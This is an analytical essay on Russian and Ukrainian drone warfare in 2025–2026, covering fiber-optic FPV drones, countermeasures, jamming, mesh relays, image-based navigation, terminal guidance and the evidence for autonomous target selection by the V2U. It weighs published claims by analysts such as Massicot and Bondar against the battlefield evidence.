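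Trade figures allow a rough estimate of how many Russian drones could use fiber-optic control. The Washington Post, as cited by Euromaidan Press, found that Chinese shipments of optical fiber to Russia rose from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 miles (about 528,000 kilometers) in August. The August shipments were enough for about 850 drones a day at 20 kilometers of fiber each, or 1,700 at 10 kilometers. Euromaidan Press puts Russia's total use in 2026 at 10,000 FPV drones a day, so supply at the August 2025 rate would cover between 9 and 17% of them. Imports may have grown since, and some fiber may come from other suppliers, but a majority across the whole front would have required several times as much fiber as China was sending in August 2025.

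Tatarigami concludes that Ukraine's allies should extend export controls to fiber, reels and the machinery that makes them. Russia has few alternatives at home. UNITED24 Media has reported a drone strike on the country's only manufacturer of fiber-optic cable.

Ukraine also depends on China. The same trade data show only 72 miles of fiber going to Ukraine in August 2025, enough for about a dozen short spools. That cannot be Ukraine's whole supply, because its workshops were buying finished Chinese spools on AliExpress in spring 2025. An engineer in the Azov Brigade said at the time that Ukrainian manufacturers were beginning to replace the Chinese spools.

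### Nets, guns and the search for operators

Both armies have hung netting over supply roads, sometimes for kilometers. The netting catches propellers, but Russian pilots have flown drones under the edge and hit vehicles inside. Ukraine also covered its high-voltage transformers with concrete shells and nets, but Hunder (2026) reports in *Russia evades Ukraine electrical substation defences with small, unjammable drones* that fiber-optic FPV drones got past such defenses and damaged substations in the Sumy region. Armor and earthworks can also block a drone, and Braszko advises soldiers to dig trenches with overhead cover and no straight lines.

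Fiber-optic drones are easier to shoot down because they are heavy and slow, but Sutea calls shotguns a last resort. Detecting the drones is harder. A Ukrainian medic said in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* that evacuation crews had fitted jammers to their ambulances and planned trips around drone detectors, until fiber-optic drones made both much less useful. Radar, microphones and infrared cameras can replace radio detectors, since a heavy drone is loud and its fiber shows up in infrared. These sensors are little help against a drone that is lying still, and ISW reports that Russian crews near Kostiantynivka land fiber-optic drones beside supply roads and start them again when a vehicle approaches.

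Interceptor drones also need early warning, and there is little public evidence of how they perform against fiber-optic FPV drones. Russian crews have begun using fiber-optic interceptors to ram Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, because the bombers carry jammers to disrupt radio-controlled interceptors. One Russian blogger complained in September 2025 that fiber-optic interceptors were in short supply.

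Attacking the crew avoids having to find the drone in flight. The fiber glints in sunlight, and several threads running to one spot mark a launch site, so Skhid recommends moving often. Rubikon hunts Ukrainian pilots, and Ukraine hunts Russian pilots in return. *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that one of the four posts belonged to Rubikon.

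### Massicot's advice on electronic warfare

Massicot wrote in October 2025 that Ukraine's partners should supply more air defenses and invest more in its electronic warfare systems. Two months earlier, Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* (2025) said in its subheading that electronic warfare "became obsolete overnight". If that were true, her advice to invest more in electronic warfare would be wrong.

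Given the shares in the table, jammers still appear to be useful. Suppose a truck's jammer stops 80% of the radio-controlled drones that attack it. If a fifth of all attacking drones use fiber, the jammer stops 64% of the total. If three-fifths do, it stops 32%. That is a serious loss of protection, but removing the jammer would be worse because Russia could then return to radio-controlled drones, which are lighter and more agile and don't need Chinese fiber.

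Her advice also concerns a different threat, the long-range drones used in Russian strikes, which fly too far for fiber. It directly follows a sentence about Russian drone and missile strikes becoming larger and more complex. ISW made nearly the same recommendation in February 2026, when it was already tracking fiber-optic drones closely, calling for more electronic warfare together with weapons that physically destroy drones.

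The advice is weakest close to the front. Massicot predicts in the same essay that the last 10 miles before the front line will become even more dangerous to cross, and fiber-optic drones can reach most or all of that area. Another jammer on each truck would help less there than better sensors, more guns and more strikes on drone crews.

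## Relay networks, onboard navigation and target recognition

Fiber-optic spools reach about 50 kilometers at most, and Russia's long-range Geran drones attack cities much farther away. An ordinary radio link cannot cover such distances either, even with no jammer in the way, because the Earth's curvature hides a low-flying drone from its operator. Two antennas lose sight of each other at roughly:

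maximum distance in kilometers = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other), with heights in meters

An operator using a 30-meter mast can reach a drone 100 meters above flat ground at up to about 64 kilometers. A drone at 3,000 meters stays within the operator's line of sight for almost 250 kilometers, but it is also within line of sight of every radar and jammer within a similar distance.

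Both armies relay their drones' radio signals through other drones or satellites. They have also built drones that navigate on their own and drones that steer themselves onto a target a person has picked. At least one Russian design probably picks its own target.

### Mesh networks and satellite links

In a mesh network, drones relay one another's signals. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russian relay chains start at ground stations near the front or along the Russian and Belarusian borders. Commands pass from drone to drone, and video travels back to the operator. Michael Bohnert, a defense researcher at RAND, compares the network to a bucket brigade with three or four parallel lines, where buckets can also pass between lines. If one drone drops out, the signal can take another route.

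On September 29, 2026, Russia released video of a drone strike on the Inkom business center in Kyiv. An operator had flown the drone live and received its pictures despite the city's jammers. Serhii Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president on defense technology, explained that a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled almost three kilometers overhead, relaying the signal and filming.

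The relay's position made the link hard to jam. Because received power falls with the square of distance, a relay 3 kilometers away delivers 2,500 times as much power as an equal transmitter 150 kilometers away, so a jammer needs that much more power to block the signal. The relay itself is easier to jam because it may have to pick up commands from a station more than 100 kilometers away while flying in plain view of the city's jammers. Shooting it down also breaks the link, unless another drone can take its place.

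Herts (2026) puts the range of live control at 150 to 175 kilometers in *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones Become a Network"), an abridged translation of a report by the British consultancy Calibre Defence. Chinese mesh modems cost $2,000 to $12,000, while Starlink terminals cost a little over $400. The report says that Russia turned to mesh after losing Starlink in February 2026, but also that many Russian drones have used mesh modems since 2025, so the cutoff probably sped up a change already under way.

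Herts wrote in late October that Ukraine could not jam these networks, but on December 2 Beskrestnov said that jamming over Kyiv was stopping radio-controlled Gerans. Both may be right if Ukraine strengthened Kyiv's jammers that autumn, or if only Kyiv has enough of them.

Ukraine relies more on satellites and often controls its mid-range strike drones through Starlink. *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Hunder, 2026) cites Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots who said Russian forces were installing powerful jammers against Starlink and camouflaging their cargoes.

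A satellite link can also fail because of its supplier. In mid-October, speed restrictions affected SpaceX's military package for Ukraine's Starlink terminals. According to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026), Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the disruption. A change that small could be ordinary variation.

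Mesh and satellite links change only the path of the signal. A person still watches the video, chooses the target and can call off the attack.

### Navigation by stored images

Image-based navigation lets a drone find its position without satellite signals. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the planned route. In flight, the onboard computer finds the best match between the camera's view and these pictures, then calculates how far the drone has strayed.

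Ukraine's military intelligence service disclosed a Russian terrain-matching navigation system called Susanin on October 5, 2026. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that the upgraded Geran-4 uses it alongside satellite and inertial navigation, and that a new version of the Geran-5 has a similar system. Beskrestnov said that ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation and that Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

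The evidence for Susanin is good because Ukrainian specialists found it on the drones, although that does not show how accurately it works. Russian announcements are weaker evidence. In August, *Глаз дрона* ("The Drone's Eye"; Leonova, 2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, described a navigation system that engineers had presented for use under jamming. It uses visual odometry, which estimates movement from how the ground shifts between video frames. This method needs no stored map, but its errors build up over distance. The announcement is a developer's claim and does not show that the system has been used in combat.

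Cloud, fog, fresh snow and darkness can disrupt the matching of camera images to maps, and open water gives the computer little to compare. In *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, Stanovych (2026) reports a warning from an adviser to Ukraine's president that Ukraine may have to turn off lights, starting with roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which darkness and cloud do not affect.

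Less is public about Ukraine's image-based navigation than about Russia's, apart from the map matching in Ukraine's Storm Shadow missiles. Ukraine publishes what it finds in Russian wreckage and has good reason to keep details of its own drones secret. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, says more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use at the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). That total does not separate navigation from target recognition.

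With this kind of navigation, a person still chooses the destination before launch. But without a control link, nobody can redirect the drone if an ambulance parks there after launch.

### Terminal guidance

Jamming is usually worst over the last few hundred meters, and terminal guidance removes the need for a link there. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone's software steers to keep that part of the picture centered. At 100 kilometers an hour, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. The operator cannot correct a mistake once the link is gone.

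*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines several Russian systems of this kind. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, used Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel.

The Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognizing what the object is. This keeps the computing simple, but smoke, trees or a similar object nearby could make the drone lose its target. Bondar considers the method about as resistant to jamming as optical fiber, without the weight of a spool. She reports that every mass-produced Molniya has basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancets.

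The Lancet shows why manufacturers' claims need checking. Its maker, ZALA Aero, said it hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports said the upgraded model had better guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has separately described switching on an AI aid for the last part of an attack, so the aid may well exist, but the naval strike is poor evidence for it.

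Ukraine uses terminal guidance on mid-range drones such as the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X. The Strategist credits these drones with severe damage to Russian supply lines and says they operate more than 100 kilometers behind the front. A pilot can fly the drone most of the way over Starlink and let the software finish the flight if Russian jammers break the link. Ukraine's newer interceptors also use AI guidance to hit jet-powered Gerans.

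The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells its cheapest guidance module for $150. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, wants standard tests of how such products perform in battle, because many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting earlier in the war and not all of it worked. Without such tests, it is hard to tell how often a cheap module lets a drone complete an attack that jamming would have stopped.

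### The V2U and target selection

A drone that selects its own targets needs no operator during the attack, though people still decide where and when to launch it and what its software should look for. The best-documented Russian candidate for such a drone is the V2U, a small drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometers, or more than 100 with a gasoline engine.

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Her evidence comes in several kinds:

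| Evidence | Type | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| V2Us from June and July 2025 contained LTE modems for mobile networks | Recovered hardware | An operator may have been able to intervene |
| V2Us from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link | Recovered hardware | Nobody could control them after launch |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, reportedly running the YOLOv5 neural network | Recovered hardware and technical reporting | The drone could detect objects in its camera images |
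| Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission in May 2025, circled and attacked a gathering of vehicles and civilians | Reported combat use | The group may have chosen its own target |
| The drones had distinctive markings on their wings | Observed images | They may have recognized one another by sight |

The missing modem is strong evidence that no operator steered the later drones. It does not prove that they chose their targets, because a drone without a link can also fly to a point its crew set before launch. The computer and neural network make target selection plausible. The May 2025 attack would be the most direct evidence of this, but it took place before the first modem-free drones were found. The V2Us recovered in the following two months could still communicate, so an operator may have been involved in the attack.

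The evidence that V2Us operate as a swarm is weaker. Ukrainian observers describe six or seven flying in formation, scattering when air defenses hit one of them and then regrouping. Bondar suggests that the wing markings let the drones keep track of each other without radio, but calls this "inferential".

Jamming does little against a V2U drone without a modem, but the drone's recognition software can still fail. A neural network trained to find vehicles may miss a camouflaged truck or select a civilian one, and no operator is watching to notice the error.

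### What got through over Kyiv

Jet-powered Gerans have attacked Kyiv almost constantly since late summer 2026. Twenty-nine of them attacked the city and its suburbs on December 2. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) lists damage to four apartment buildings, the National Opera House, the German Embassy and other sites. Nine people died and nearly 50 were injured.

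Beskrestnov said that day that two electronic-warfare "domes" protect the capital. One stops Gerans from using satellite navigation to reach targets, and the other stops radio-controlled ones. The drones that still get through rely on their own guidance, so he said the city is under attack essentially "anywhere". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* translates this as "at random".

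He added that jamming cannot bring these drones down or send them to a particular area. It can still influence their routes. An officer whose unit operates jammers near the Belarusian border showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps on which Russian drones began avoiding his position after the jammers arrived. Detours use fuel and shorten a drone's effective range.

Beskrestnov's account fits the scattered damage, but that does not prove that the Gerans chose those buildings. A drone with working image-based navigation should still reach the address its crew programmed, so Susanin alone would not produce random hits. The drones may have selected targets badly or gone off course. The impact locations cannot show which happened, but recovered electronics could help. The Strategist, citing Beskrestnov, reports that a variant called the Geran Seeker recognizes targets and guides itself onto them.

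Jamming can therefore endanger residents, because a drone diverted from the power station or headquarters its crew intended to hit may strike an apartment building instead. Stopping it altogether means shooting it down. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, calling even the 20% that are not shot down "a bloody awful situation". At that rate, about six of the 29 drones would have got through. Beskrestnov pointed out that Ukraine makes its own jammers but imports the effective missiles.

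### How much jamming explains

Drone makers use image-based navigation almost entirely because of jamming. Satellite navigation is cheap and accurate when it works, so without jamming they would have little reason to add a camera and stored maps.

Mesh networks are a response to distance more than to jamming. A Geran over Kyiv would be out of direct radio range even without jamming, and Russia urgently needed a replacement for Starlink after SpaceX cut off Russian users. Terminal guidance helps against jamming, but it would also help when a hill blocks the signal or the pilot has little experience.

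The motives for target selection are harder to separate. Removing the V2U's modem left Ukraine no control signal to jam, and Bondar considers electronic warfare a major reason for Russia's pursuit of autonomy. A drone without a link also needs no pilot in flight. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, and some of its contract soldiers get only three weeks of training before they fight. In 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported a shortage of Russian drone pilots. Operator shortages are therefore a plausible motive, though none of this evidence shows that Russia built the V2U for that reason.

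Ukraine also values speed. Tsvok told The Strategist that "the advantage goes to whoever makes decisions faster", and gave the example of software that analyzes battlefield video, finds about 70% of enemy equipment and detects a target in around 2.2 seconds. That software supports people at command posts, so the example does little to explain why a drone should attack without them.

Cost and scale have a clearer effect on drones. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Russia can launch thousands of Molniyas at that price, so simple software that improves each drone's chances of success is worth more than a sophisticated system on a few.

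Russia's interest in autonomy also predates this war's jamming. The drone maker Kronshtadt was promoting swarms in 2021, including a plan for one large aircraft to direct up to 10 small drones. Bondar found no evidence that Russia ever fielded such swarms. The plan depended on continuous data exchange within the group, which jamming could have disrupted. The autonomous functions that reached the front were mostly simpler ones that let a drone carry on after losing a signal. Jamming therefore better explains which kinds of autonomy Russia fielded than why it wanted autonomy.

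### Massicot on swarms and military AI

In *How Russia Recovered*, Massicot reports that Russian military experts expect uncrewed systems to become the most important weapons of the century. They foresee swarms of autonomous drones that overwhelm defenses, tiny drones that are hard to spot, and drones that look like birds or insects. They are also exploring how to field AI-based weapons and decision aids by the early 2030s. Russian strategists fear that commanders without good AI tools will lose to opponents who have them.

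These are Russian expectations and plans. Massicot herself forecasts that Russia will integrate more drones, robots and other autonomous systems across its forces. She also judges that investment in AI remains relatively modest, which limits what Russia can do in the near term.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet support the Russian experts' hopes for swarms. Kronshtadt's swarm never got past the concept stage, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The V2U formations are the closest thing to a swarm in combat, but they consist of a handful of drones that may follow one another by sight, far too few to overwhelm air defenses.

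The Russian experts' estimate of the early 2030s for AI-enabled weapons now looks late, at least for simple ones. Ukraine was recovering V2U drones with AI computers months before Massicot published her essay, and the Molniya already had basic machine vision. The experts may mean more demanding systems, since she says the military is also exploring AI for hypersonic missiles and air defense. A drone's ability to follow a high-contrast object is not evidence that those systems are close to ready.

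Her point about investment holds up better for large systems than for small drones. According to Bondar, Russia adapts open models from Western and Chinese developers rather than trying to compete in frontier AI. More than half of the AI-related components recovered from its drones came from companies based in the United States. Because Russia can buy ordinary commercial chips and reuse existing software, it has put limited autonomy on cheap drones despite a modest budget. Decision-making systems for commanders need much more data, computing power and integration, so a shortage of money should hurt more there. In February 2026 Russia set up a presidential commission on AI that includes the defense minister, which suggests that AI is a priority but does not show that Russia can build these larger systems.

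Massicot writes that the Russian military is thinking about how AI could "automate commands". She discusses swarms and AI-enabled weapons but does not say whether a person should approve each attack. Bondar reports that Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while China has repeatedly stressed international limits.
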